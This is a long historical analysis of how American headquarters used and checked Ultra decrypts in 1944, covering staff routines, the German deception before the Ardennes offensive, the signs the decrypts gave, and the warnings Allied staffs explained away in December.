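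On 9 August Ultra revealed Hitler's order to continue the attack, even though the units involved were now in danger of encirclement. Military History Now explains that Hitler sent the order by radio because he no longer trusted the landlines after the attempt on his life on 20 July. Hinsley attributes the large volume of decrypts that summer more generally to the fighting, which had destroyed German landlines. The volume rose enormously from 18 June and again from the beginning of August.

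American commanders were forming their opinion of Ultra while the Germans were retreating and had to send by radio much that they would normally have sent by wire. Hinsley says that the volume stayed high until the end of the war. A representative therefore could not have learned from the size of his daily bundle of decrypts that the Germans were keeping a particular plan off the radio.

Mistakes also did less harm during the pursuit across France. Rosengarten wrote that "intelligence is unimportant when you are winning", because the Germans no longer had the means to carry out the intentions the Allies were reading.

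### Acting on a lack of warning

In southern France, the American commander of the Seventh Army based part of a major decision on what Ultra had not reported. His army landed on 15 August, and two days later decrypts indicated that the Germans were withdrawing from the south and south-west. He had to decide how far to pursue them. If he sent most of his force up the Rhône valley, the Germans might attack his right flank from the Maritime Alps and cut his supply line.

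According to the NSA synthesis, Ultra gave "no indication" of anything but a defensive attitude on that flank, so the commander chose to pursue. He gave priority to unloading fuel and vehicles at the beaches, and sent the 36th Infantry Division to reinforce a column already deep in the German rear. Together they blocked the German escape route at Montélimar. The German 19th Army fought its way out but lost all its heavy equipment.

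The decision was reasonable. Decrypts had shown a general withdrawal, which made a German attack from the Alps less likely, and an army in retreat would probably have had to use radio to organise one. But the decision's success did not show whether Ultra would have given warning of a flank attack. If the Germans were not planning one, there would have been no decrypts about it, however good or bad Ultra's coverage was. The synthesis, compiled after the Ardennes, nevertheless includes the case among ten typical examples of Ultra's use in operations.

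At Brest, in contrast, the Americans could check Ultra's accuracy. Other sources put the German garrison at half the size the decrypts suggested, and within a week a count of prisoners had proved Ultra right. From then on, according to the synthesis, Ultra "always had a receptive audience" at the Ninth Army, which was conducting the siege. The count was good evidence that Ultra was accurate, and the staff also concluded from it that when Ultra and other sources disagreed, the other sources were wrong.

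### Arnhem, September 1944

Commanders did not always act on Ultra, however. In September Field Marshal Montgomery, who commanded the British 21st Army Group, planned to drop three airborne divisions in the Netherlands to seize a chain of bridges as far as Arnhem on the Rhine. Decrypts from earlier in the month had shown that the Germans were sending battered armoured units, including SS troops, to refit in an area that included Arnhem. The decrypts did not make clear how many tanks and men those units still had.

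Historians usually say that Eisenhower's intelligence chief, Kenneth Strong, was worried enough about the SS armour that Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, raised it with Montgomery, who dismissed the concern. The operation began on 17 September. Only about 2,400 of the roughly 10,000 men who landed around Arnhem came back across the river. Hinsley lists Arnhem among the setbacks the Allies might have avoided if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

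Commanders could accept the decrypts as true and still go ahead if they believed that the SS divisions were too weak to matter after their losses in France, and the divisions were indeed far below strength. Arnhem therefore suggests that a warning from Ultra was not enough to stop an operation. It does not show that commanders would have ignored Ultra as readily when it supported their plans. In southern France Ultra had favoured the bold course that the commander took, whereas at Arnhem it was a reason for caution at a time when many senior officers thought the German army was close to collapse.

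### Three headquarters and their routines

How far a headquarters could check Ultra depended on who saw it and when. The best descriptions of these arrangements are in the reports that the American representatives wrote in May 1945. *ULTRA* (1945), a National Archives catalogue entry for the collection, describes them as informal reports for an Anglo-American team evaluating Ultra for future use. The representatives already knew about the Ardennes offensive when they wrote, but many of the routines they described dated from the summer and autumn of 1944.

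At the 12th Army Group, Bradley first attended an open briefing in the War Room, based on sources that the whole staff could discuss. At 9.45 he joined his senior staff and the commander of the Ninth Air Force for a closed session in the Ultra room. According to a report by Lieutenant Colonels Charles Murnane and Samuel Orr, which Howe reprints, this session began with the past 24 hours of Ultra. The G-2 or his intelligence chief then pointed out enemy intentions that Ultra or other sources had revealed. Bradley discussed his plans in the same meeting, and the generals agreed on targets for air attack.

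The head of the order of battle section, who tracked German units, had full access to Ultra. He read all the messages every day and compared them with prisoner interrogations and other new reports. Murnane and Orr praised this arrangement because he could guide the interpretation of open sources and prevent the staff from circulating reports "contrary to Ultra information". The army group also influenced its armies' views by sending them a weekly summary based on Ultra and open sources.

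This was good practice by the standards of 1944. The 12th Army Group combined Ultra with other intelligence, as Marshall's letter required, more thoroughly than either of the armies under it. The 1945 synthesis endorsed the same approach and called Ultra "the guide and the censor" of conclusions from other sources.

A source corrected to match Ultra can no longer confirm it. Suppose Ultra misplaces one German division in 20 and prisoner reports misplace one in five. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same division only once in 100 cases, so agreement between them is strong evidence. If an officer corrects the prisoner reports to fit Ultra, the two always agree, and both are wrong once in 20 cases. A commander who hears them in separate briefings may think the prisoner reports independently confirm Ultra.

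Murnane and Orr described a safeguard against reports that contradicted Ultra. The order of battle chief was still free to keep a prisoner's report of a division that did not appear in the decrypts, because it did not contradict them. But an officer who checked such reports against Ultra every day might well have given less weight to those he could not check.

Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, uses the same reports to defend these staffs against Bradley's later complaint that they had come to regard Ultra as "virtually infallible". He argues that decrypts made sense only with context from other sources, and that the routines for combining them limited overreliance. The reports show that officers consulted other sources, but not that those sources could overrule Ultra. At the 12th Army Group, officers combined sources partly to remove any information that Ultra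 contradicted.

The Third Army kept its order of battle work separate from Ultra. Three Ultra officers in turn asked the G-2, Colonel Oscar Koch, to give access to Captain Gerber, who led the order of battle team. Koch refused because he thought it insecure to let more people in, and because he wanted to use Ultra to check a picture that Gerber's team had compiled entirely from other sources. Church, the last of the three to ask, thought the army was wasting valuable information about German units.

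He had a point, since errors that Ultra could have corrected might remain on Gerber's map. But Koch's arrangement also made it possible to estimate how much Ultra was missing. Suppose that Gerber's team identified 20 German units opposite the army, and that Koch could find 15 of them in the decrypts. If the two lists were independent, Ultra's coverage of such units would be about 75 per cent. At the 12th Army Group the same calculation would tend to give too high a figure, because the list of units was based partly on Ultra. Koch had the data to make this estimate, though he may never have done so.

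The separation was incomplete. Patton and his senior staff heard the Ultra briefing at about nine o'clock, immediately before the open one, so they already knew the Ultra intelligence when they heard the other evidence. Gerber could probably also use German field signals in simpler codes, which mobile American units intercepted near the front. A German order for radio silence would have reduced both that source and Ultra.

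At the First Army, much depended on Colonel B. A. Dickson, who had been the intelligence officer of II Corps at Kasserine. In his 1980 talk *The Ardennes Campaign*, Pogue said that Dickson had early on come to dislike intelligence sources outside his own headquarters. Dickson resisted having officers from the OSS, the American wartime spy service, attached to it. He also made Rosengarten an ordinary member of his section and often gave him other work. Pogue was speaking with hindsight, though he had served as a historian with the First Army and interviewed Dickson soon after the war.

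Rosengarten's own report supports part of this. At first Dickson took the signals to the army commander and the chief of staff twice a day, unsorted and without comment. Later Rosengarten was allowed to see them, but only after everyone else. He began keeping records and plotting a map, and used them to show Dickson that the section had overlooked a good deal of valuable intelligence.

Such records matter even more for noticing what is missing from the signals. An officer who reads signals one at a time learns what the Germans reported that day, but he needs a card or map showing when a division last appeared to notice that it has been absent for three weeks. The 12th Army Group kept such an index, arranged by German unit. At the First Army, the work depended on Rosengarten's persistence.

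Dickson read the Ultra decrypts himself, so his dislike of outsiders did not make his judgement independent of them. It mainly cut him off from people who might have challenged his reading. One was Brigadier General Edwin Sibert, whom Bradley had chosen as G-2 of the 12th Army Group, a post Dickson had wanted. Pogue found that each man insisted his information was better than the other's. But both were reading the decrypts, so any gap in them could mislead both men, even if they disagreed about what the Germans would do.

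Dickson gradually let Rosengarten sort and then edit the signals. By the beginning of the Ardennes offensive, Rosengarten was writing them up twice a day, with a note on whether the situation had changed and why. Dickson himself still read the result to the commander. When Rosengarten asked whether it was his duty to make sure the army made the best use of Ultra, he was told that he was criticising the command.

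## What the decrypts showed before the Ardennes offensive

Rosengarten, who handled the Ultra signals at the US First Army, reported after the war that "no clue came from Ultra" about the German offensive that struck his army on 16 December 1944 (quoted in Deming, 1989, *German Deception in the Ardennes*). Historians have made much the same claim. Pogue said in his 1980 talk that "nothing was coming from Ultra", and Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, writes that Hitler's ban on radio "cancelled out ULTRA".

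Bletchley read very little German army traffic in the autumn of 1944, but it went on reading messages from the German air force and the railways. The Allies were also reading the Japanese ambassador's reports from Berlin. These sources contained many signs that Germany was preparing an attack in the west, but they did not give its place, date or objective.

### How the Germans hid their preparations

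Hitler ordered the creation of the Sixth Panzer Army on 13 September 1944, with a counteroffensive in mind. According to ibiblio's *Chapter XX*, from Pogue's official history of Eisenhower's headquarters, General Alfred Jodl presented a draft plan on 11 October. Field Marshal Walter Model's Army Group B would attack with 29 or 30 divisions through the Ardennes, the forested hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg. It was to destroy the Allied forces north of a line from Antwerp through Brussels to Bastogne. Many of the attacking troops had to assemble in the Eifel, where the hills continue into Germany.

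Very few people knew of the plan at first. The Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, which reproduces a chapter of the US Army's official history, says that Hitler personally chose the officers who could be told. At Rundstedt's and Model's headquarters, these were the commander, his chief of staff, the operations officer, the quartermaster and one aide. Rundstedt's planners kept a separate war diary without a secretary. Everyone signed an oath accepting the death penalty for a breach of secrecy. Liaison officers carried information between the headquarters, watched by security agents. They could not travel by air, because in 1940 a German plane carrying two officers and the plans for that year's offensive had made a forced landing in Belgium.

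General Hasso von Manteuffel, who commanded the Fifth Panzer Army, recalls in *Hasso Manteuffel* (2022), a postwar account since put online, that his staff learned of the Ardennes plan in stages, each as late as possible. "We only wrote down what was absolutely necessary", he says. Deming claims that Hitler kept the plan from even Rundstedt until the last possible moment, but according to Pogue's history, Rundstedt and Model formally received it on 1 November, more than six weeks before the attack.

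These precautions kept the plan off the channels that Bletchley could read. In March 1944 Bletchley had broken the teleprinter link between Berlin and Rundstedt, which would normally have been a likely route for such a plan. But officers carried the plan by hand, so even reading every message on the link would not have revealed it.

From about 10 November hundreds of officers had to help move troops and supplies, and Hitler gave them a cover story, "The Defensive Battle in the West". According to the story, Germany feared that the US First and Ninth Armies would break through to the Rhine between Cologne and Bonn. It was therefore gathering a strong counterattack force north-west of Cologne, and a smaller force of worn-out divisions in the Eifel to protect the flank. The story was believable because the Allies really were attacking towards the Rhine. German field commanders accepted it until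 the last hours before the offensive, and some could not understand why the high command refused to send its reserves into the fighting around Aachen.

The German cover story, that the troops were moving for defensive reasons, could mislead the Allies through genuine messages as well as planted ones. An officer explaining a troop movement by radio would have given the defensive reason, believing it was true. Bletchley would have decrypted his message correctly, as it had decrypted Rommel's orders in 1941.

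Near Cologne the Germans let the Allies see part of the build-up. Many trains and columns moved by day, extra anti-aircraft guns arrived, and radio traffic increased with the number of troops. On 20 November the Germans invented a Twenty-Fifth Army of ten divisions, some of which belonged to the Sixth Panzer Army. In the Eifel, all road and rail traffic moved at night. Newly arrived guns could not fire ranging shots, and only units already facing the Americans could use their radios, a sensible exception because sudden silence might have attracted attention. At the last moment, the divisions near Cologne were to slip south and join the forces in the Eifel.

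Rosengarten thought the Germans had no cover plan. Deming corrects him by citing a German high command order of 5 November that describes the deception in detail. The operation's code name, "Watch on the Rhine", also suggested defence.

### What happened on the army's radio networks

*The Sixta History*, the traffic analysts' account from the summer of 1945, reports very low activity on the German army's networks in the west throughout October and November. It attributes this to a policy of Rundstedt's headquarters. siginthistorian, who reprints the passage, adds that the army could make more use of landlines as it neared the German border.

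The radio silence of 13 October, for the move of the Fifth Panzer Army's headquarters, covered the area of Army Group G, south of the Ardennes. On 9 November the analysts detected another silence, which covered certain static units, though they suspected that it applied to all the forward radio links in the west. One forward network passed a single message that day and remained almost inactive through December. The analysts also stopped hearing two of Army Group B's main networks, the supply network after 7 November and the operational network after 10 November.

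The operational network resumed on about 15 November. By the end of the month the supply network was active again, and the army group had two more operational networks, one of which the analysts first identified on 1 December. A new Sixth Panzer Army network appeared on 28 November. The links from the armies back to higher headquarters were rather busier than usual, while the forward network was nearly silent. The analysts concluded that Army Group B had been testing its communications for the offensive. But they said they based this on later events, and in November the same pattern could have come from an army group reorganising its networks for a defensive battle.

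Bletchley could read few messages on these networks. Hut 6 broke Bantam, the main western key, only three times in November. If each break opened one day's messages, Bletchley could read Bantam for about a tenth of the month. According to *The Sixta History*, army decrypts therefore gave no indication of the coming offensive.

The commands kept receiving other messages. Van Doren cites Ralph Bennett's count of more than 11,000 Ultra signals sent to them between 1 October 1944 and 31 January 1945. Half of these, an average of 40 to 50 a day, concerned the western front. Van Doren argues from this count that Ultra did not dry up, but it does not prove this for November, because the period includes more than six weeks of fighting after the offensive began, when the Germans probably used radio much more. Even so, a headquarters could receive plenty of accurate Ultra about airfields and trains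 while Bletchley was reading almost nothing in the army's main key.

### September and October: a new panzer army

Van Doren lists 29 decrypts or groups of decrypts, dated between 18 September and 15 December, that he thinks pointed to an offensive. He takes most of them from Bennett's *Ultra in the West*. He usually gives only one date for each, without making clear whether it is when the Germans sent the message or when Bletchley read it.

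The first warning came from Magic. Hitler met the Japanese ambassador, Oshima Hiroshi, on 4 September. Oshima reported the conversation on 6 September, and the Americans decoded the relevant part on 8 September. Hitler had said he would open a large-scale offensive in the west once he had rebuilt the air force and raised a new army of more than a million men. When Oshima asked when, Hitler replied, "at the beginning of November".

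The report accurately described what Hitler intended at the time, but the plan was not yet complete. According to Van Doren's chronology, Hitler did not decide to attack through the Ardennes until 9 October, and he then had late November in mind. The only army group Hitler mentioned to Oshima was Army Group G, which was to make an earlier counterattack to stabilise the front and had no part in the Ardennes plan.

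Ultra revealed the new Sixth Panzer Army, under the SS general Sepp Dietrich, within days of its creation. A decrypt dated 18 September contained orders to rest and refit for four SS panzer divisions and three heavy tank battalions that now belonged to the army. By 25 September, Ultra had given the locations of all its rest areas and shown that the Panzer Lehr Division had joined it. On 11 October, a message about clothing showed that the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions were in the army's area.

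A German message of 5 October described the full extent of the refitting programme, but Bletchley did not decode it until 20 October. Two days later, decrypts showed that Hitler had personally ordered the refit and that the army came directly under the high command. Panzer Lehr had to be ready by the end of the month.

On 26 October Bletchley read an order from Hitler to set up a special force for a "special undertaking in the west", whose volunteers had to know English and American idiom. Antony Beevor describes this message in a chapter that the blog johnshaplin reproduces. Some of the men later crossed the American lines in American uniforms. Beevor also mentions a message of 31 October in which a fighter wing quoted Göring's order that all fighters be convertible to fighter-bombers within 24 hours. This suggested that Göring wanted them to support ground troops.

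### November: trains, fighters and photographs

Railway messages revealed some of the troop movements that the planners had tried to hide. The German state railway, the Reichsbahn, eventually carried the equivalent of 66 divisions before the attack. On 3 November its messages revealed two movements for the Fifth Panzer and Seventh Armies, one of 41 trains and the other of 28. A week later another message showed that the headquarters of the Sixth Panzer Army and the 12th SS Panzer Division were crossing to the west bank of the Rhine. The transport authorities complained that one panzer division was 36 hours behind schedule, another 24 and a third 12.

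Army Group B also needed the air force to protect its trains. On 5 November it asked for fighters to cover the unloading of important troop transports in an arc around Cologne. Thirty more such messages followed over the next 45 days, and the places to be covered shifted towards the area directly east of the Ardennes. The army had nearly stopped using its own forward radio networks, but its requests to the air force could still reveal its movements.

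Air force messages also showed that fighters were assembling in the west. From 8 November the air force command in Holland was asking for fuel for fighter groups that would arrive in "the special contingency known to you". On 14 November Bletchley read that fighter units in the west must not display unit badges or markings. On 16 November the command responsible for airfields in the central Rhineland asked for daily reports on their readiness for a *Jägeraufmarsch*, or assembly of fighters.

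According to Van Doren, the air force used the word for a build-up of strength to support an operation. German messages had also used it for the Allied preparations for the Normandy landings, and the analysts at Bletchley understood what it meant. The assembly reversed a recent plan called "The Big Blow", under which the Germans had concentrated their fighters at home against Allied bombers. A decrypt of 23 November reported that the assembly was complete.

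Oshima had meanwhile asked about the offensive again when he met the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, on 15 November. Ribbentrop told him that Hitler still intended to attack on a large scale but could not yet fix the time or method. When Oshima suggested that a war of attrition might be wiser, Ribbentrop answered, "Absolutely not!" The Allies distributed a summary of the conversation on 20 November and the full text three days later.

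The ambassador sent his own assessment on 21 November, and the Americans decoded it on 24 November. He thought Germany would have to open "a road of blood one direction or the other", possibly after repulsing the current Allied offensive. This was close to what happened in the west, but the Allies could not tell from "one direction or the other" which front the Germans would choose.

On 24 November, Army Group B also urgently asked the air force for reconnaissance of the area around Eupen and Malmedy, and of the route from Prüm in the Eifel to Houffalize in Belgium. It repeated this request almost every day for the next three weeks. On 29 November it began asking daily for reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings from Liège to Givet. The Meuse, about 50 miles behind the American front in the Ardennes, was the first major obstacle on the way to Antwerp.

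By then Ultra had located several of the divisions near Cologne. The 9th and 10th SS were at Euskirchen, south-west of the city, on 21 November, and the 2nd SS reached München-Gladbach three days later. A decrypt of 26 or 27 November showed that the headquarters of the 1st SS Panzer Corps had arrived south-west of Cologne and taken command of seven panzer divisions.

### December: the last two weeks

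On 1 December Bletchley read that the air force had cancelled courses for its Nazi political officers because of an "impending special operation". The next day Army Group B made a particularly urgent request for fighters to protect troop movements in the Moselle valley, south of the Eifel. An air force message showed that the movements involved 12 formations, including the Führer Escort Brigade, which had grown out of Hitler's personal guard. The high command also ordered 1,000 trucks withdrawn from Italy for the Sixth Panzer Army.

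The air force held a conference of fighter commanders near Cologne on 5 December. Soon afterwards a ground-attack wing arrived from the eastern front. The fighter command in the central Rhineland reported 340 aircraft, up from 168 a week earlier, although only 164 of the 340 were ready to fly. On 8 December the air force assigned reconnaissance of the Meuse to units flying the Arado 234, a new jet. In Van Doren's view, this diverted the jets from urgent missions over ports and airfields.

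Ultra also revealed that the SS formations were keeping radio silence. Beevor dates the discovery to 1 December. Van Doren dates it to 10 December, attributes it to a message from the fighter command Jagdkorps II, and cites the page in Bennett's book, which is based on the original signals. The later date is therefore better supported, and it would mean that the Allied commands learned of the silence six days before the offensive instead of 15. Both dates could be right if Jagdkorps II sent the message on 1 December and Bletchley read it on the 10th, but neither writer mentions such a delay.

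Webster, the traffic analyst, wrote that in December he and a colleague had read another message about radio silence, an order setting up a new network for all the armoured divisions, including some from the Russian front. Its stations were to stay silent except for occasional keying too short for the Allies to take a bearing. The intercept stations listened on the announced frequency and heard only the call signs and a little keying. According to Webster, officers of his unit discussed whether this looked like preparation for a counteroffensive, but decided not to tell Hut 3 because they would look silly if they were wrong.

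If Webster remembered correctly, Bletchley had one of the clearest signs of an attack and did not pass it on. *The Sixta History*, which he helped write within months of the event, only partly supports his account. Its passage on the Ardennes mentions the new Sixth Panzer Army network of 28 November but neither the order nor the meeting. siginthistorian cites evidence of delay and selection that does not depend on Webster's memory. By that account, Hinsley's official history shows that Bletchley did not decrypt some messages until days after intercepting them, and that it did not circulate one report Hinsley considered important.

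### Which signs fitted only an attack

Most of these decrypts were consistent with either a planned major offensive or just a reserve to stop the Allies at the Roer, the river east of Aachen that the First and Ninth Armies were trying to cross. Such a reserve would also have to attack once the Allies were across, so evidence that the Germans were preparing to fight with tanks and aircraft was not enough to tell a limited counterattack from a large offensive.

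| What the decrypts showed | Why it also fitted a defensive reserve | What this left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The refit of the Sixth Panzer Army under Hitler's control | A defender also rebuilds tank divisions and saves them for a counterattack | The army stayed out of the heavy fighting in November |
| Trains and divisions arriving west of the Rhine | Many unloaded around Cologne, behind the threatened Aachen front | Later requests for fighter cover moved towards the Ardennes |
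| The *Jägeraufmarsch* | Fighters could protect troops defending the Roer | The new units did not help at the front or against the bombers before 16 December |
| Trucks from Italy and the Führer Escort Brigade | A counterattack also needs transport and good troops | Hitler was taking resources from another front and releasing his own guard |
| Radio silence among SS formations | The Germans had silenced units before to hide an ordinary move | This silence covered all SS formations at once |

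Van Doren considers Dietrich's appointment a clear sign of an offensive because Dietrich had a reputation as a driving commander. This is weak evidence, since Hitler might have wanted the same man to lead a counterattack. The location of the divisions was also ambiguous, because a railway from Euskirchen ran north-west to the Roer front, but a branch went south into the Eifel.

The order for English speakers was harder to explain as a defensive measure, because troops holding a river line do not need to know American idiom. But a raid or sabotage operation could explain it, so the order did not necessarily point to an attack by a panzer army.

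Army Group B's requests for reconnaissance were stronger evidence of a large attack. A defender at Aachen might want photographs of Liège, since Allied supplies and reinforcements could pass through it. He had much less reason to want Givet, far to the south-west, or the route from Prüm to Houffalize, which crossed the quiet part of the front. The army group requested both day after day, and together they covered ground an attacker would have to cross to reach the Meuse, and bridges he would need once there. No single request proved that an attack was planned, and the reconnaissance might also have been meant to watch for Allied reinforcements. But taken together, the requests fitted an offensive through the Ardennes much better than a defence of the Roer.

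Only Oshima's reports explicitly described a large offensive in the west. They were open to doubt because Hitler and Ribbentrop had reason to sound confident in front of an ally, and the first date had already passed. The reports were evidence that Germany intended to attack, and the trains and aircraft were evidence that it was gathering the means, but neither was enough to identify the operation. The decrypts from late November onwards supplied both kinds of evidence, along with the reconnaissance requests that linked them to a particular area.

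### What was missing

No decrypt named the Ardennes as the place of attack. The requests for photographs of Prüm and Houffalize came closest, but they did not assign any division to a sector. Even accurate reports of where the tanks were could mislead, because several of the divisions were near Cologne and moved south only in the final days. By then the units heading for the Eifel had orders to stay off the radio.

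The Allies also did not have the date. Hitler's directive of 10 November required the build-up to finish by 27 November, but Allied attacks held German divisions at the front, and the new divisions took longer to prepare than he expected. Moving the forces then used so much fuel that the Germans had to wait for more. Zabecki says they eventually planned to attack on 12 December but postponed the operation for four days because of the weather. A decrypt giving the date planned in November would therefore have been wrong.

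The decrypts also did not reveal that the Germans meant to reach Antwerp and cut off the Allied armies to the north. A reader could infer from the reconnaissance that they hoped to reach the Meuse, but the initial requests for fuel, fighters and photographs would have been much the same for either objective.

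## How the warnings were explained away in December 1944

Besides decrypts, American headquarters in December 1944 had information from prisoners, patrols, air reconnaissance, civilians and front-line troops. A few of these reports pointed to the Ardennes more directly than anything from Bletchley. While Pogue was preparing his official history after the war, an assistant went through the intelligence reports of units at every level for the three and a half months before the attack. Pogue said in 1980 that the reports gave an astonishingly good picture of what was happening.

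Nobody had put all those reports together in 1944, and they were sparsest along the threatened front. Major General Troy Middleton's VIII Corps, part of the First Army, held much of that front. Hugh Cole, in the official history of the battle reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, writes that Middleton's three infantry divisions had to cover about 85 miles, roughly three times what American doctrine allowed. Before 16 December, VIII Corps identified four of the ten German divisions facing it, and the 99th Division, to its north, identified three of twelve.

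### Prisoners, civilians, noise and photographs

The Allies lost some of their usual sources when they reached the German border. Civilians in France and Belgium had told them a great deal, but few Germans would. According to *Battle of the Bulge* (Barth, 1993), a US Army War College study, no OSS agent crossed the German lines before the offensive. The Germans also removed the men they thought most likely to desert, such as Alsatians, from their forward units. Only five German soldiers deserted on the Western Front in the first 12 days of December. On the last nights before the attack, the Germans spread straw on the roads and flew aircraft low over the area to cover the noise of tanks.

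Cole, in the Sons of Liberty Museum's chapter, picks out seven American reports from 13 to 15 December that might have raised the alarm, including two of vehicles heard moving at night. The 28th Division played down its own report because it had heard the same thing three weeks earlier, when one German unit relieved another. The 106th Division had just arrived at the front and had no such experience. One of its regimental commanders rebuked his intelligence officer for describing the noise as enemy movement.

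Joe Soya, who commanded a company of the 28th Division, told Van Doren in 1982 about a similar conversation. He had warned his new battalion commander on 13 December that German patrols kept probing his position without fighting, and that he heard heavy equipment all night. The commander asked whether he was getting nervous. Soya was remembering this 38 years later, but his account fits the division's written reports.

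On 14 December a woman named Elise Dele, who had escaped through the German lines, told the 28th Division that the woods near Bitburg were full of German equipment. Bitburg lies in the Eifel, opposite the centre of Middleton's front. Middleton's intelligence officer took her seriously enough to send her to First Army headquarters, but according to Barth she arrived on the day of the attack.

The other four reports came from prisoners the 4th and 106th Divisions captured on 15 December. All four spoke of fresh troops and a big attack, perhaps on the 16th or 17th and certainly before Christmas. Two were deserters who did not quite believe it, since their officers had promised such attacks before. A third, who was wounded, made some impression on his interrogators, but he was under morphine and they decided to question him again later.

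Only four of the seven reports reached VIII Corps, which passed them to the First Army, and only one reached the 12th Army Group. Van Doren searched six books on the battle for similar cases and found 24 from the same three days. Four of the 24 reached the First Army, and one of those also reached the army group.

*The Battle of the Ardennes* (Mocello, 1999) describes a report that bypassed the chain of command. Ivan Peterman, a newspaper correspondent, had driven along the front on 15 December and seen the Germans moving bridging equipment towards the river Our. That evening he told an old friend, General Courtney Hodges, who commanded the First Army. Hodges said he would try to find reinforcements but doubted that they would amount to much. Even if this account is accurate, no reinforcements could have reached the front by morning.

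Weather grounded all American reconnaissance aircraft on only one of the last days before the attack, 13 December, although Allied officers often blamed it for the lack of air reconnaissance. According to the Sons of Liberty Museum's chapter, the group supporting the First Army flew 71 missions between 10 and 15 December. Only three covered the area opposite VIII Corps, all over Trier on the 14th. The corps's divisions kept asking for more, but the air staffs gave these requests low priority because the Allies were attacking further north and south. The First Army's airmen therefore had little chance to find evidence that might have raised the priority.

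Elsewhere, from late November, pilots reported many more columns on the roads, hospital trains west of the Rhine, Tiger tanks on railway wagons and 50 searchlights in one place. Nearly all of this was on routes that led to the Eifel but also to the Roer or the Saar, where the Allies were attacking. On 10 December SHAEF's intelligence staff noted that troops were still moving towards the Eifel but assumed that most were passing through.

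### Rotation, fuel and the panzer army

According to Pogue, Allied staffs noticed German units arriving opposite the Ardennes and concluded that the Germans were using the sector as the Americans did, to give new divisions some experience before sending them somewhere harder. About six days before the attack, VIII Corps reported that this practice showed that the Germans wanted to keep the sector quiet.

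The Germans had rotated divisions through the sector, so it was reasonable at first to explain new arrivals as rotation. But to tell rotation from a build-up, the Allies needed to know whether about as many divisions were leaving as arriving, and departures were probably harder to detect. A single prisoner could reveal a new division, but a staff might conclude that an old one had left merely because nobody had met it lately, when it could be hidden in the woods behind the front. In the first days of December SHAEF still thought that departures roughly balanced arrivals.

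A few people had begun to doubt that the Germans were only rotating divisions through the Eifel. Van Doren, drawing on a later history by Charles MacDonald, says that on 5 December Middleton told the commander of the Ninth Army that the Germans in front of him were now building up instead. Around 10 December a terrain specialist at the 12th Army Group suggested that one of every two divisions entering the Eifel stayed there, and that the traffic passing through hid the build-up. Bradley then asked Eisenhower for a newly arrived armoured division for the Ardennes, but Eisenhower sent it to another army group.

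Middleton also had orders to make the Germans think American reinforcements were arriving, so that they would move divisions to his front. *The Winter Counteroffensives*, the chapter on the offensive in Pogue's official history (on ibiblio), quotes Middleton citing these orders as proof that nobody was greatly alarmed about the sector. Anyone who knew of the scheme could have taken new German divisions as a sign that it was working.

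Pogue's second example is fuel. The Germans issued strict orders to save petrol for the offensive, and the Allies took these orders as a sign that Germany was running out. Barth adds that Ultra contributed to this mistake. Decrypts from low-level German air force units reported shortages and reduced flying almost every day, and Allied staffs assumed that the whole air force was in the same condition. The reports were true, but a squadron short of fuel could not tell whether the high command had none or was holding it back. The Allies were partly right, since lack of fuel helped to delay the attack and the Germans never had enough to reach Antwerp.

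The third example, the Sixth Panzer Army, was the easiest to misread. Allied staffs thought it was a reserve held to counter their own offensive towards Cologne, which is what the Germans designed their cover story to suggest. According to Pogue, all three explanations rested partly on the belief that Ultra would have revealed an imminent attack.

### What the headquarters predicted

American intelligence officers listed what the enemy could do and left their commander to judge what the enemy intended, whereas the British also tried to predict intentions. Pogue warns in the ibiblio chapter that an officer who lists every possible course of action can usually claim afterwards to have predicted the right one. A commander needs at least a rough place, time and strength. The Germans attacked on 16 December on a front running south from around Monschau. The estimates that Pogue, Cole and Van Doren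 describe compare with the actual attack as follows.

| Date | Headquarters | Where the staff expected an attack | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November | First Army | Between Aachen and Venlo | Before the Allied offensive of 16 November, if the Germans were ready |
| 17 November | 12th Army Group (annex) | No particular place | Any foggy morning, with under half an hour's notice |
| 21 November | 12th Army Group | East of Aachen | When the Allied attacks had run down |
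| 7 December | SHAEF | Possibly the Ardennes | Unclear |
| 10 December | First Army, no. 37 | Between Roermond and Schleiden | After the Allies crossed the Roer |
| 12 December | 12th Army Group | The Roer front | After the Allies crossed the river |
| 13 December | Third Army | Between Aachen and Düren | During the next Allied attack across the Roer |
| 15 December | First Army (supplement) | Prisoners spoke of Aachen | Between 17 and 25 December |

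The annex of 17 November gave the best warning of how the Germans might attack. On 27 October two German mobile divisions had attacked out of the Peel Marshes in the Netherlands, very poor ground for tanks, and advanced five miles in two days. In it, Sibert's staff at the 12th Army Group concluded from this attack that the Germans could mass such a force near the front "without any of our sources becoming aware of it". They added that the enemy could not be trusted to attack "according to the 'book'".

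Van Doren treats the annex as proof that the army group knew an attack could come without warning. It does show that someone there had considered the possibility. But two divisions with 50 tanks are much easier to hide than 30 divisions. An officer could have accepted the annex and still believed that Ultra or some other source would reveal any serious threat.

Four days later the same staff reasoned that if German infantry could stop the November offensive without help from the Sixth Panzer Army, that army would be free for a major counter-offensive once the Allies were exhausted. This is roughly what happened, but the staff still expected the attack near Aachen and thought the Sixth Panzer Army was unlikely to leave the area.

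Dickson's estimate no. 37 for the First Army, dated 10 December, became the most famous warning. He reported a build-up around Bitburg and Wittlich, unusually high morale among prisoners, and a captured order calling for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect". He expected the Germans to stake everything on a counter-offensive, using every weapon they had. But he placed its southern limit slightly north of the Ardennes and thought it would come only after the Allies had crossed the Roer. He also repeated the theory that German divisions were being rotated through the sector opposite VIII Corps. A commander who believed the estimate would have strengthened his front around Aachen.

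The First Army's report of 15 December came much closer to the date of the attack. Its staff mentioned prisoners who expected an attack between the 17th and the 25th, but thought it would probably be a limited one to cheer up German civilians at Christmas. When VIII Corps reported that new troops might have arrived opposite the 9th Armored Division, the First Army said this was very likely an ordinary relief.

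For a time, the Third Army, south of the Ardennes, had the best idea of where the Germans would attack. In a late November diary entry quoted in The History Reader's *December 16, 1944*, Patton wrote that the First Army was making "a terrible mistake" by leaving VIII Corps static. On 9 December his G-2, Koch, told him about the forces assembling in the Eifel. According to Van Doren, Koch counted four German divisions in the line opposite VIII Corps and five in reserve, two and a half times the strength facing the Third Army. Patton authorised limited planning in case they attacked. Yet by 13 December the Third Army was again predicting in its printed summary that the Sixth Panzer Army would fight near Aachen.

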